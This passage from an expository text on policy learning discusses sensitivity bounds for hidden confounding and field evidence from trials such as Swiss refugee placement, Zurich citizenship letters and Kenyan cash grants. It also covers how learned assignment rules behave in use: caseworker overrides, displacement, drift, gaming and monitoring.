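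Jin and colleagues also turn the worst-case bounds into doubly robust scores, so standard policy tree software can search for the best rule. Regret then shrinks at the usual √(v/n) rate, even with flexible machine-learning models. Kallus and Zhou's earlier method needs propensity score estimates that converge faster than such models usually can. Jin and colleagues describe that method as tailored to smoothly varying rules, although Kallus and Zhou also provide an algorithm for decision trees.

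In a simulation with 2,000 people and a true Λ of about 4.5, the usual rule treated 95% of people. As the assumed Λ rose, the earlier method quickly stopped treating people, while the sharper improvement rule cut back more gradually. The improvement rule's true average outcome was highest when the assumed Λ was about 2.7, well below the true value, because full caution against a worst case that didn't occur did more harm than good. When the assumed Λ was above the true value, the worst-case welfare rule did better.

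### Job training: nearly everyone or almost no one

Jin and colleagues applied their method to 9,223 applicants from the Job Training Partnership Act experiment. The experiment assigned eligibility at random, but about 23% of applicants did not follow their assignment. Of the 6,133 eligible applicants, 2,118 did not take part, while 43 of the 3,090 ineligible applicants did. Participation was therefore partly a choice, and motivated people or those without childcare duties may have been more likely to take part.

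The rules could use one cut-off for education and one for previous earnings. Each participant's outcome was earnings minus $1,216, the average cost of the services.

| Rule | Λ | Whom the rule trains |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 1 | Nearly everyone: more than 7.5 years of education, earnings below $40,800 |
| Best worst-case welfare | 2 | At least 10.5 years of education, earnings below $35,144 |
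| Best worst-case welfare | 2.5 | About 4.6% of applicants |
| Best worst-case improvement | 1.5 or more | Almost nobody |

Jin and colleagues highlight the rule at a Λ of 2, which favours people with more education and lower earnings. But their calibration produced a Λ of 2.5 for the improvement aim and 4.5 for the welfare aim, and at those values the rules assign almost no one to training. The selective rule that looks most useful therefore allows for less hidden confounding than the calibration estimated.

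When a depth-two tree had the option of leaving applicants to choose for themselves, it made training compulsory for 93.5% of them and barred the other 6.5% at a Λ of 1. Allowing for a modest amount of hidden selection, at a Λ of 1.5, removed the case for compulsion, and the tree left 98.5% to choose.

### Head Start: what a changed tree means

The second application concerns Head Start, a US federal programme that prepares children from low-income families for school. The data come from a long-running national survey and cover 3,826 children, of whom 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 attended another preschool, and 1,051 attended no preschool. The outcome was a vocabulary test score. A depth-two tree could split on family income, the mother's score on an aptitude test, and the child's weight at birth and at preschool entry.

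The usual tree assigned no one to Head Start and sent children from poor families to other preschools, which charge fees. At the calibrated Λ of 3.6, the worst-case welfare tree assigned 7.6% of children to Head Start, all from poorer families whose mothers had very low test scores. It recommended no preschool for most children. Trees for other values of Λ between 1.5 and 4 had the same structure and assigned either 5.1% or 7.6% of children to Head Start.

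Jin and colleagues say that the robust tree fits the programme's mission. That may be a good reason to prefer it, but it is not evidence that these children would learn more in Head Start. Both trees are based on the same records and differ only in the assumption about hidden selection. The results show that the usual tree depends on unconfoundedness, but they don't show which tree would produce better scores.

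The way the worst case is calculated may explain part of the change. Outcomes in a programme are observed only for people who took it, so the worst case lowers only the estimates for everyone else. This penalises programmes that few similar people took. Suppose two programmes have the same average outcome, 80% of a group took one and 20% took the other, and the worst case lowers the average for people who did not take a programme by five points. The group's average then falls by one point for the common programme and four for the rare one. Head Start serves poor families, so it was probably more common among the children whom the robust tree assigns to it. The tree could then be assigning them to Head Start because many of them already attended it.

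Calling the robust tree conservative is also questionable. Nearly three-quarters of the children had attended some preschool, so recommending none for the majority would be a drastic change. The results from the tree that could leave the choice to families are a better guide to what these data can support. It did so for 91% of children at a Λ of 1.5 and 96% at a Λ of 2 or more.

Another result suggests that the trees are fragile. When the choice option was available and Λ was 1, the tree gave no family the choice, so it should have matched the usual tree. But it assigned 1.2% of children to Head Start, while the usual tree assigned none. The difference may come from random variation in the machine-learning estimates.

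### Choosing Λ

Researchers cannot determine Λ from the data, because it describes the influence of unrecorded factors. Jin and colleagues call the choice of Λ an important unresolved issue and recommend trying a range of values.

For Head Start, they used the recorded characteristics to choose Λ. They left out one characteristic at a time, re-estimated the propensity scores, and measured how much each child's odds of treatment changed. The 95th percentile of this change was a factor of 1.5 for the child's sex, 2.6 for the mother's test score and 3.6 for family income. They set Λ to the largest factor.

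This assumes that no hidden trait mattered more than the most influential recorded one. Nothing guarantees that, and the limit may be set too low. When the analyst leaves out family income, the mother's education and test score partly stand in for it, so the odds change less than they otherwise would. Using the 95th percentile also excludes the 5% of children whose odds changed most, although the model requires the limit to hold for everyone.

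For job training, they compared the sensitivity bounds with bounds based on the random assignment of eligibility. They raised Λ until the lower sensitivity bounds were at least as pessimistic as the lower bounds from random assignment for 80% of applicants, which gave 2.5 for one aim and 4.5 for the other. But hidden selection happened in the past, so its strength cannot depend on what a planner wants to achieve now. The two numbers are better understood as settings for how cautious each rule should be.

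It may be more useful to report the value of Λ at which the decision changes. In the motivated-client example, that value is 3.4. People who know the office can then judge whether caseworkers might have given some clients a 77% chance of training and others with the same record a 23% chance.

With typical employment data, the decision can change at a low Λ. Suppose months in work among similar people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten. The worst case then lowers an estimated effect by 3.2 months at a Λ of 1.5 and by 5.5 months at a Λ of 2. The short course in Flanders has an estimated average effect of 3.4 months, so its worst-case effect would be barely positive at 1.5 and negative at 2.

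When Λ is large, a rule that must improve on its baseline therefore keeps the baseline's assignments. More records of the same kind will not change this, because the width of the interval depends on Λ and on how much outcomes vary, not on the number of people. Recording what caseworkers know could help by making a smaller Λ believable.

### Instruments and the people they cover

Another approach uses an instrument, something that affects which programme people get but is otherwise unrelated to how they would fare. In one example, eligibility for job training was assigned at random. About 65% of eligible applicants took part, compared with 1% of ineligible applicants, so eligibility determined whether about 64% of applicants, known as compliers, trained. Dividing the difference in average earnings between the eligible and ineligible groups by 0.64 gives the average effect of training on compliers.

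We learn nothing from this about the 35% who would decline training even if they were eligible, yet a rule that made training compulsory would apply to them too. As Jin and colleagues point out, an office cannot tell in advance which new applicants are compliers, and another instrument would have different compliers. For example, an analyst who used differences in the number of course places would learn about people who get a place only when there are plenty.

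Some methods extend the results to everyone, but they require stronger assumptions or an instrument that can change almost anyone's participation. Others use an instrument only to obtain bounds. D'Adamo used such bounds to minimise worst-case regret, and the resulting rule assigned about 96% of the same applicants to training. The worst-case improvement rule assigned almost nobody to training at a Λ of 1.5. Both rules are designed to be cautious, but they use different bounds and guard against different mistakes.

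An employment office may be able to avoid the problem by offering training instead of requiring it. Eligibility was random, so the experiment measures the effect of an offer on everyone, including those who turn it down. Rules of this kind, which Kitagawa and Tetenov studied, need no assumption about why people accept.

Researchers can also assume that compliers and other people with the same record would fare alike under a given programme, which statisticians call principal ignorability. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) relaxes this assumption with a sensitivity parameter, Λ. In simulations with 2,000 people and a Λ of 5, rules that maximised an estimated worst case had an average worst-case regret of 0.017 to 0.036, compared with 0.084 for a rule that assumed principal ignorability. This measure favours rules built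 for the worst case, yet the rule that assumed principal ignorability still reached 97% of the best possible worst-case value. One of the worst-case methods relied entirely on a model of outcomes, and its regret rose to 0.105 when that model was wrong.

### Learning from a fixed rule

The sensitivity model cannot help an office that follows a fixed rule, because the office's data have no overlap. Nobody has seen how people on one side of a cut-off fare under the other side's programme.

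*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by restricting how outcomes can vary with people's characteristics and keeping the existing rule as a fallback. For example, suppose an office trains everyone with fewer than 12 months of past work, and trained clients with 11 months go on to work 14 months on average. Suppose also that each extra month of past work changes the average outcome with training by at most half a month.

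| Months of past work | Outcome without training (observed) | Outcome with training (possible range) | Possible effect | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.0 | 13.5 to 14.5 | +1.5 to +2.5 | Train |
| 13 | 12.4 | 13.0 to 15.0 | +0.6 to +2.6 | Train |
| 14 | 12.8 | 12.5 to 15.5 | −0.3 to +2.7 | No training, as before |

The office can safely raise the cut-off by two months. The range gets wider further from the old cut-off, so the office keeps the old decision there. The half-month limit plays the same role as Λ. If an extra month of past work could change the outcome by 2.5 months, the office could not move the cut-off at all.

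The 2022 draft of *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* applies the method to 1,891 cases involving a pre-trial risk assessment, which gives judges simple scores and recommendations to help them decide whether to release defendants. The method changes the assessment's warning flag in some settings and keeps the existing rule in others. Its safety guarantee covers only the average over all cases, so a particular group can still do worse under the new rule. An office could check the worst case separately for each group it wants to protect, but each check would use data from fewer people, making the old rule more likely to stay in place.

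## What happens when a learned rule enters a working service

A rule's policy value assumes that everyone goes to the programme the rule picks and that this makes no difference to anyone else. In a working office, the average gain per client is

gain in use = (share of clients whose programme changes) × (average effect of the change on them) + (effect on other people, per client)

A rule can be right about every client and still achieve nothing, because the first factor may be zero.

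### A system that caseworkers ignored

In 2005, the Swiss government tried out a statistical system in 21 employment offices (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009, *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*). For each client aged 25 to 55, the system predicted the months of stable employment over the next year under six to eight options, including no programme for now. One client's predictions were 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search course. The screen showed the statistically best options in green and the worst in red. The system used a best-score rule with a margin of error, and was much more complex than a short tree.

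The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and 137 others in the same offices no access. They had already excluded caseworkers who declined to take part. Those with access had a one-hour introduction and were free to choose any programme.

Most caseworkers carried on as before. About 15% never opened a prediction, and nobody looked at the predictions for almost two-thirds of the clients concerned. The researchers also calculated predictions for the control group's clients but kept them hidden. In both groups, the programme that the caseworker chose within 90 days matched the top prediction for 12% of clients and matched any of the green options for 29%. Opening a prediction also had no measurable effect on the choice.

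Caseworkers may have trusted their own judgement more, or feared that the system would later become binding. They also had different aims. In a survey about low-skilled clients, around 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal was to improve the client's personal situation, and only 25% chose a rapid return to work, which the law emphasises. The trial could not show whether the predictions were any good, because hardly any caseworkers acted on them.

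Other countries have had similar trouble. Canada spent five years developing such a system but never used it, partly because caseworkers saw it as a threat to their jobs. The United States avoids the problem with a national scheme that automatically refers people to services, starting with those most likely to use up their unemployment benefits. The scheme ranks people by that risk rather than by how much they would gain from the services. Behncke and colleagues report that in a Michigan pilot, targeted referrals of welfare recipients improved employment cost-effectively compared with random referrals.

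### Letters chosen by a policy tree

Compliance is easier when the programme is a letter. Ahrens, Stampi-Bombelli and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation*, learned a policy tree in one trial and tested it in another. The city of Zurich wanted more immigrants who qualified for Swiss citizenship to apply. It wrote one letter explaining the application process, one about the language and civics requirements, and one from the mayor telling readers they were welcome to apply.

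In October 2021, the city sent one of these letters, chosen at random, to 60% of 5,145 eligible immigrants and nothing to the rest. The researchers fitted a depth-three tree to the results, which split people by years in Switzerland, age and two nationality groups. The second trial, in May 2022, covered 1,717 people who had not yet received a letter. Half got the letter assigned by the tree, and half got one chosen at random.

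| Tree compared with | Simulated from first trial | Estimated after second trial |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | +5.5 (1.0) | +5.1 (1.6) |
| A random letter | +2.7 (0.5) | +1.9 (1.4) |
| Process letter for everyone | +4.5 (1.1) | +2.9 (1.5) |
| Requirements letter for everyone | +1.4 (0.7) | +1.5 (1.5) |
| Welcome letter for everyone | +2.2 (0.9) | +1.3 (1.5) |

The figures are percentage points on the share who applied, with standard errors in brackets. The last column uses data from both trials.

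The tree did better than every alternative, but only its lead over sending no letter is statistically significant. The 95% interval for its lead over the welcome letter runs from −1.7 to +4.3 points. Other estimation methods gave a lead of 1.1 to 1.3 points over that letter. The requirements letter was the best single letter in the first trial, but the welcome letter was slightly ahead once the second trial was included.

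A larger trial might show whether the rule does better than a random letter, but Zurich may be too small for one. The second trial would have needed about 7,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 1.8 points. Only 5,145 immigrants in the city met the criteria for the whole study.

### Refugee placement

The best evidence that a learned rule can work in a public service comes from a trial of refugee placement in Switzerland, which assigns each refugee to one of its 26 cantons and restricts moves between them. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,000 cases (individuals or families) that the migration authority placed from January 2020 onwards.

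The software, GeoMatch, predicted how much each refugee would work in each canton over three years. It then recommended the canton that would raise total employment the most within the official quotas. Placement officers saw this recommendation for a random half of the cases and, for the other half, a canton drawn at random under the same quotas, which is close to normal practice. Officers did not know which kind they were seeing, and they followed 97% of the recommendations.

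Over three years, refugees in the control group worked in 22.3% of months. The share was 2.2 percentage points higher in the GeoMatch group (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), or about 0.8 extra months of work over the whole period. After 36 months, at least one person had a job in 47.7% of control cases, and the share was 5.2 points higher in the GeoMatch group. Both groups had the same quotas, so the gain came from matching people to cantons better, not from sending more of them to places with plenty of jobs.

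The trial's gain of 10% was much smaller than the roughly 40% to 70% estimated in the 2018 article that introduced the method, which used simulations based on American and Swiss data. Part of the gap may come from tighter constraints in the trial. The software had no information on education, occupation or work experience, and it had to balance nationalities across cantons.

Hidden selection was probably less of a problem here than in employment offices. Swiss officials place refugees based on their files, without meeting them, and mostly disregard the refugees' preferences. The officials therefore know little beyond what is in the records, which makes unconfoundedness more plausible.

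### What overriding a rule does

A caseworker who overrides a rule may know something that the records leave out, or may simply dislike the rule. Let O equal 1 if the caseworker overrides the rule π for a client and 0 otherwise, and let c be the programme the caseworker chooses instead. The average outcome in use is then

V(use) = V(π) + E[O · (Y(c) − Y(π))]

Overrides help if the affected clients do better on average in the programme the caseworker chose than they would have done in the one the rule recommended. The frequency of overrides does not measure this benefit.

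Suppose a policy tree assigns 100 clients with similar records to a course. Eighty of them each gain two months of work, and the other 20 each lose three months, perhaps because they have health problems that are not in their records.

| Clients the caseworker exempts | Average gain over no training |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| The 20 who would lose | 1.6 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.8 |
| 20 of those who would gain | 0.6 |
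| 60 chosen at random | 0.4 |

A trial has to test the rule together with the people who will use it. Comparing caseworkers who see the rule's recommendations with caseworkers who don't measures the effect of introducing the rule. If the law allows decisions without human review, a third group in which the rule is binding would show whether overrides improve outcomes. Comparing clients whose caseworkers overrode the rule with other clients would not show this, because caseworkers choose when to override it.

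Differences between the two Swiss trials probably explain much of the gap in compliance. Employment caseworkers meet their clients about once a month and have views of their own. Placement officers never meet the refugees, and without the software they would have had little reason to prefer one canton to another. The officers also could not tell GeoMatch's recommendations from random ones, so the trial does not show how they would treat a recommendation they knew came from an algorithm.

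Behncke and colleagues argue that caseworkers with full discretion may ignore the system, but that binding rules waste their knowledge and can damage their motivation. They suggest paying caseworkers a bonus to follow the system during a pilot. This would at least test the predictions, but it would also discourage overrides that help clients.

### Letting people choose

A rule can also leave the decision to the person concerned. Ida, Ishihara and colleagues tested this with 3,870 Japanese households in the summer of 2020, in *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (2021). The programme paid households for using less electricity than usual on hot afternoons. The researchers randomly assigned households to three groups: 1,486 were enrolled, 1,577 were left out and 807 could choose. Of those given the choice, 37% signed up.

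Afternoon electricity use fell by about 9% among the enrolled households and by 5% among those with a choice. Assuming the offer did not affect the households that declined it, those that signed up cut their use by about 13%, while the others would have cut theirs by about 7% if enrolled. The households that chose to enrol were thus the ones that responded more strongly, which is useful because each enrolment costs money.

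The 2022 version, *Choosing Who Chooses*, uses a policy tree that leaves out 24% of households, enrols 31% and lets the other 45% decide whether to enrol. The tree's estimated net benefit is 42% higher than that of the best rule that gives no household a choice. The researchers estimated this from the trial data and did not test the finished tree in a second trial. In the 2021 draft, the tree left out 19% and enrolled 37%, so the exact split depends on how the analysis is done.

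Choice works well when people's reasons for joining match the aim of the programme. A client who picks a computer course because it will lead to a job helps the office reach its target, unlike one who picks it to put off the job search.

### When one person's job is another's loss

All the estimates of policy value in employment offices assume that one client's assignment does not affect another's outcome. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*. The programme offered intensive help from private agencies to graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible jobseekers who would get an offer (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly selected the individuals within each area.

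After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people without one in the same area. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas where nobody got one. People with an offer were only 0.4 points ahead of people in those areas, a difference indistinguishable from zero. By 12 months, even the advantage over their neighbours had gone.

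The loss of 2.1 percentage points is significant only at the 10% level. It fell mainly on men and was larger where jobs were scarce. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised evaluations, people not offered the programme in extremely competitive job markets were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Crépon and colleagues cite a British study of a programme for young unemployed people that found no significant effect on people outside it.

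Displacement can mislead a policy tree as well as inflate its value. Suppose analysts compare clients who were helped with clients who were not in the same towns:

| Share in work | Helped | Not helped, same town | Towns without the programme | Apparent effect | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 30% | 26% | 30% | +4 | 0 |
| Builders | 32% | 30% | 30% | +2 | +2 |

The tree gives scarce programme places to the office workers, who gain only when other office workers lose. An ordinary randomised trial within each town would lead to the same mistake, so researchers have to compare whole towns to avoid it.

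### From a few places to many

An effect estimated when 2% of clients take a course may not hold when 40% do, because more trainees then compete for the same jobs. The course itself can also change if the office has to hire teachers quickly, or if the policy tree fills the class with beginners who used to learn alongside stronger students.

Suppose a course adds four months of employment per trainee when very few clients take it, and this gain falls by a tenth of a month for each percentage point of clients who enrol.

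| Share of clients trained | Gain per trainee, months | Total gain per 100 clients | Total forecast from the 2% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 30 | 38 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 40 | 76 |
| 40% | 0.0 | 0 | 152 |

Records from an office that trained 2% of its clients contain only the first row. A simulated reassignment that keeps the number of places fixed is safer, but it can still give a course mostly to people who compete for the same jobs.

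The French trial varied the share of eligible graduates with an offer to measure whether people without one lose more as that share rises, but it had too little statistical power. Eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young jobseekers, so raising the share of them with an offer from 25% to 75% raised the share among all young jobseekers by less than ten percentage points. The losses of those without an offer did not clearly grow with the share. Crépon and colleagues cite another French study in which training helped young people less in places where more of them took part.

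Using a rule at full scale can also improve its results. GeoMatch could use only half the places because the control group had the other half. If all the places were available, more matches would be possible.

### Drift

Conditions can change after an office fits its rule. Bansak and colleagues found no effect distinguishable from zero for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but a gain in months employed of 3.9 percentage points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. GeoMatch moved people to cantons that it ranked higher in both periods, but in the earlier one its ranking of the top cantons had almost no relation to who found work, probably because the models were trained on pre-pandemic data. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and the difference between the periods is only borderline significant without statistical adjustment.

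The trial team retrained the models about every quarter. When the outcome covers three years, retraining helps only slowly, because full results exist only for people who arrived at least three years earlier. Data on early employment would be available sooner, but relying on them may favour programmes with quick results that do not last.

A short tree can go out of date even if every programme works exactly as before. In the earlier example with four groups of clients, the one-question tree gave no training to people with much past work, because it would have cost the young ones two months and gained the older ones only one. If redundancies at an old factory raise the share of older people in that end group from a half to 80%, the average effect of training becomes

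0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = +0.4 months

Training the whole group is now better than training nobody. An office can spot this kind of drift quickly by counting how many people fall into each end group.

Programmes also change after a rule is learned. The Swiss employment system of 2005 used data on people who registered between 2001 and 2003, and some courses had since changed content or provider. In Zurich, a website change broke a link in the requirements letter more than five months after the city sent it. This did not affect the results, but a tree would have kept assigning the letter with the broken link.

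### Gaming a published rule

Anyone who can read a tree can work out which answers lead to which programme. In Japan, the payment depended on how much a household's afternoon electricity use fell compared with July, so a household that knew this could have used more in July to raise its payment. Ida and colleagues told participants about the calculation only on 31 July, and July use did not differ between the groups. They note that customers in other studies of such payments have often inflated their baseline use.

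When an office publishes its tree, clients can see how it assigns them to programmes. The Flemish tree uses age and country of birth, which clients cannot change, but it also uses whether they know any Dutch. An immigrant who does not want orientation training could claim to know a little. Clients may have strong reasons to avoid being assigned to a programme. In Switzerland, for example, those who refuse one can lose benefits for a time.

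Gaming changes the mix of people in an end group. Suppose 100 clients would each gain four months from a course, but 50 others, who would each lose two, give false answers to get in. The average gain falls from four months to two. The office can't foresee this from its old records, because nobody had a reason to give false answers when it collected them.

Caseworkers can game a rule too. The Swiss system used their ratings of each client's employability. A caseworker who disagrees with a binding recommendation might change the rating until the recommendation changes, leaving no record of an override. Data from tax registers or a language test are harder to manipulate, though they cost more or may be out of date.

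### Why a rule needs exceptions

An office that always follows its tree soon has no comparison group. In the earlier example of motivated clients, the office trained a whole group, expecting them to work 13.4 months on average, but they worked only 11. The office would notice the shortfall, but a weak labour market could explain it equally well. It would not learn that the same people would have worked 12 months without the course, because all of them took it.

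Refitting the tree on the new records would not reveal a mistake in the rule, because the rule assigns all clients with similar records to the same programme, leaving no comparable clients in other programmes. Caseworkers' overrides restore some variation, but the clients they exempt differ from the others in ways the records may not show.

The remedy is to assign a small share of clients at random. For each end group, the office sets the probability, say 10%, that a client gets a comparison programme instead of the tree's choice. Because the office knows this probability exactly, the comparison does not depend on unconfoundedness. Caseworkers should ask for exemptions before the draw, so that they cannot undo results they dislike. In the refugee trial, officers checked whether a case was eligible before the computer randomly assigned it to a group.

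With n clients, a random share ε and a standard deviation σ in months worked, the standard error of the difference is about

σ / √(n · ε · (1 − ε))

The table shows how long the office must keep enrolling people to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-month effect. It assumes an end group that receives 2,000 clients a year and a standard deviation of ten months.

| Random share | Clients a year in the comparison programme | Standard error after one year's intake | Years of intake needed |
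|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 200 | 0.7 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 400 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The office must then wait for the last clients' outcomes, which takes another two years if it measures work over two years. With a small random share of clients, the office can detect large errors within a few years, but it would need decades to confirm gains as small as those in the Flemish and Swiss simulations. A trial before launch, with half the clients in each group, is much faster.

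### The ethics of a random share

Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows which programme is better. This was roughly true in the refugee trial, where the control group got something close to the usual treatment. An ethics board at Stanford University waived consent because the trial was part of routine placement and used administrative records. The Japanese households, by contrast, agreed to take part and received 2,000 yen each.

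After launch, the office believes that the tree's choice is better, so it expects clients assigned at random to do worse. If the tree really adds one month of work per client in the group of 2,000, assigning 10% at random means that 200 clients each lose a month of work. But if the tree is wrong, it harms the other 1,800 every year until somebody finds out, which is a strong argument for some randomisation. However, the clients who lose work may not be the ones who gain from the randomisation, and people who depend on benefits cannot easily refuse.

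When the tree assigns more clients to a course than it has places, the office can hold a lottery among them. This is arguably fairer than a queue, and it creates a comparison group without withholding any available place. The office can also randomise more where the evidence is weak, and exclude clients from randomisation if one programme is clearly unsuitable for them. Telling clients about the lottery and letting them object would respect them more than hiding it, though many objections would make the results less representative.

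### Monitoring and when to stop

Under a stopping rule, the office decides in advance what result will make it suspend a tree, or one of its end groups. Without one, staff can explain away a bad result. But if the office keeps checking, chance alone will eventually produce a bad result. If it tests at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions, a tree with no effect will set off a false alarm about 14% of the time. Testing at the 1% level each time keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

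For one end group, the plan could be:

1. Every month, count the clients in the group, the overrides and the places used, and investigate any sharp change.
2. Once a year for five years, compare the outcomes of clients who got the tree's choice with those of the random share.
3. If the tree's choice is worse by more than 2.3 standard errors, which is a one-sided test at the 1% level, return the group to the earlier practice.

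A tree with eight end groups needs a stricter threshold, or it will set off more false alarms. But with a stricter threshold, harm continues for longer before the office acts.

The office also has to choose when to measure outcomes. The French jobseekers were ahead of their neighbours after eight months but not after 12. The refugees showed almost no gain in the first year and the largest gain at 36 months. Because of the lock-in effect, an early check could also lead the office to stop a good training course.

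The scheme had no detectable effect on refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, so requiring proof of a gain to continue might have ended it before it reached the cohorts that gained most. Stopping only on evidence of harm would probably have let it continue, but would also let a useless system run for years.

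## Whose benefit the rule counts, and how it treats groups

Before an office can fit a policy tree, it has to choose an outcome, a period over which to measure it, and a way to add up different people's gains. The "optimal" tree is the one with the highest estimated total under those choices, so a different tree may be optimal if the office changes them.

### The outcome and the period

Because of the lock-in effect, a course usually costs its participants some work at first. Suppose a client would work the following numbers of months:

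| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Course | 3 | 7 | 8 | 18 |

A tree fitted to three years of outcomes assigns this client a course, but trees fitted to one or two years do not.

The Swiss estimates for temporary residents follow this pattern. Mascolo and colleagues found that basic courses reduced employment by 0.81 months over three years but raised it by 0.49 months in the third year alone. Training courses and employment programmes also lowered employment overall but raised it in the third year. The Swiss trees maximise third-year employment, so the early losses do not count against a programme. If basic courses kept adding 0.49 months a year, they would make up the loss in about 20 more months, but the records end after three years.

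Mascolo and colleagues counted only work in the third year because Swiss policy aims at stable, long-term employment. That choice is reasonable, but it ignores work in the first year, when clients also need an income.

It also matters whether the rule maximises employment or earnings. Over three years, the wage subsidy raised permanent residents' employment by 0.27 months but lowered their earnings by 3,871 francs, probably in part because recipients take low-paid temporary jobs. An office that maximises three-year earnings would therefore avoid the subsidy, even though on average it would count as a success if the goal were three-year employment.

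Bearth and colleagues fitted depth-three trees to the same Swiss records from 2003 using three different outcome periods. The trees assigned each person to either a computer course or a vocational course.

| Months after the start of the programme | Share assigned to a vocational course |
|---|---|
| 1 to 31 | 11.5% |
| 13 to 24 | 46.8% |
| 20 to 31 | 55.6% |

At least 44% of clients got a different course when the rule used the last period instead of the first. Bearth and colleagues suggest that vocational courses have a stronger lock-in effect, which the later periods leave out.

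### How much more a worse-off client's gain should count

Policy value, as defined so far, counts every month of work equally. An office may think that a month matters more to someone who would otherwise hardly work. Suppose it has one place on a course and two clients. The worse-off client would work 4 months without the course and 5 with it. The better-off client would work 14 months without it and 16 with it.

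| What the office maximises | Place to the worse-off client | Place to the better-off client | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of months | 5 + 14 = 19 | 4 + 16 = 20 | Better-off |
| Sum of square roots | 5.98 | 6.00 | Better-off, just |
| Average months × (1 − Gini coefficient) | 7.25 | 7.00 | Worse-off |
| Product of months | 5 × 14 = 70 | 4 × 16 = 64 | Worse-off |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same outcome. With two people, the third objective counts the lower outcome three times as heavily as the higher one. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of logarithms, so it rewards proportional gains, which are 25% for the worse-off client and 14% for the better-off client.

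Kitagawa and Tetenov developed a method for objectives like the third one in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (2021). Each person's weight depends on their rank in the distribution of outcomes, with the largest weights at the bottom. Because the ranks depend on whom the rule helps, the computer has to work out the whole distribution of outcomes under each candidate rule and can't just multiply each score by a fixed weight. Regret still shrinks with the square root of the number of people when the propensity scores are known.

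When the objective is a sum of the logarithms or square roots of outcomes, the analyst can transform the outcomes first and then compute the scores. Transforming the scores instead would not work, because a person's doubly robust score can be negative or far above any possible outcome. Outcomes of zero also need care, because zero has no logarithm and many unemployed people work zero months.

### Need against benefit in a Kenyan trial

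Assigning places by need and assigning them by benefit select the same people if the worst-off also gain most. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, using a trial of cash grants in rural Kenya. In randomly chosen villages, the charity GiveDirectly gave poor households a one-off grant of about $1,000, or three-quarters of average annual household spending.

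The researchers used 16 characteristics of 4,749 households to predict how much each would consume without a grant and how much a grant would add. They compared the neediest half with the half predicted to gain most. Consumption per head was 45% lower in the neediest half, but the effect of the grant on household consumption was 64% larger in the half predicted to gain most.

Household size was the strongest predictor of both need and gain. Larger households had more to spend per head without a grant and also gained more from one, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. Households headed by young or old people were more often among the neediest, and those headed by middle-aged people were more often among those who gained most, so choosing between the two rules also meant favouring some age groups over others.

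Haushofer and colleagues then asked how strongly a planner would have to favour the poor to prefer the neediest half. For consumption, the planner would switch at a preference equivalent to valuing an even chance of $100 or nothing at only $36. With that preference, an extra dollar for someone with nothing counts more than three times as much as one for someone who has $100. Preferences measured in an earlier laboratory study in Nairobi imply a ratio of only about 1.1.

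A planner can choose households from both halves. Even with a ratio of about 4.5, the planner's best rule for consumption gave 64% of grants to households outside the neediest half. The published version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), concludes that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

However, the result depends on which outcome is measured. On an index of food security, which records problems such as skipped meals, the neediest half gained as much as the other group. The researchers prefer total food consumption because a grant of fixed size is spread more thinly in a large household, and on that measure the trade-off reappears. But a planner who mainly wants to prevent hunger could reasonably choose the index and target the neediest.

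The results also depend on the estimation method. The researchers used causal forests for their main results and tried ordinary regression as an alternative. The regression appeared to find a group that was very poor and also gained a great deal, but the group's predicted gain was more than double its actual gain. This may be partly because random error in the forecast of a household's outcome without a grant affects the estimates of both need and gain. If that forecast is too low, the household looks needier than it is, and its estimated gain, which is the outcome with a grant minus the forecast, looks larger. An office that estimates effects this way may wrongly conclude that the neediest households also gain the most.

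### Evidence from five other trials

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the two approaches in five randomised trials. The trials covered grants to very poor families in India, the National Supported Work job programme, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery.

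In most of the trials, needier people seemed to gain somewhat more, but the estimates were imprecise. The job programme showed no visible relation between need and gain. Targeting by estimated benefit clearly beat targeting by need only in the Tennessee trial. It also looked better in the job programme, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The other three trials showed no clear difference. Targeting by need did not clearly beat a lottery in any of the five trials.

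Sharma and Wilder also calculated how much more a needy person's gain would have to count for targeting by need to be the better policy. They compared the weight given to someone at the 75th percentile of need with the weight given to someone at the 25th, and tried ratios of up to 100. The figures below come from data in which they simulated mild hidden selection by systematically deleting 5% of the records.

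| Trial | Weight ratio at which need wins |
|---|---|
| Grants in India | 1 (no extra weight needed) |
| Liquorice for sore throats | 1 (no extra weight needed) |
| Acupuncture | about 6 |
| Small classes | about 12 |
| Job programme | none found up to 100 |

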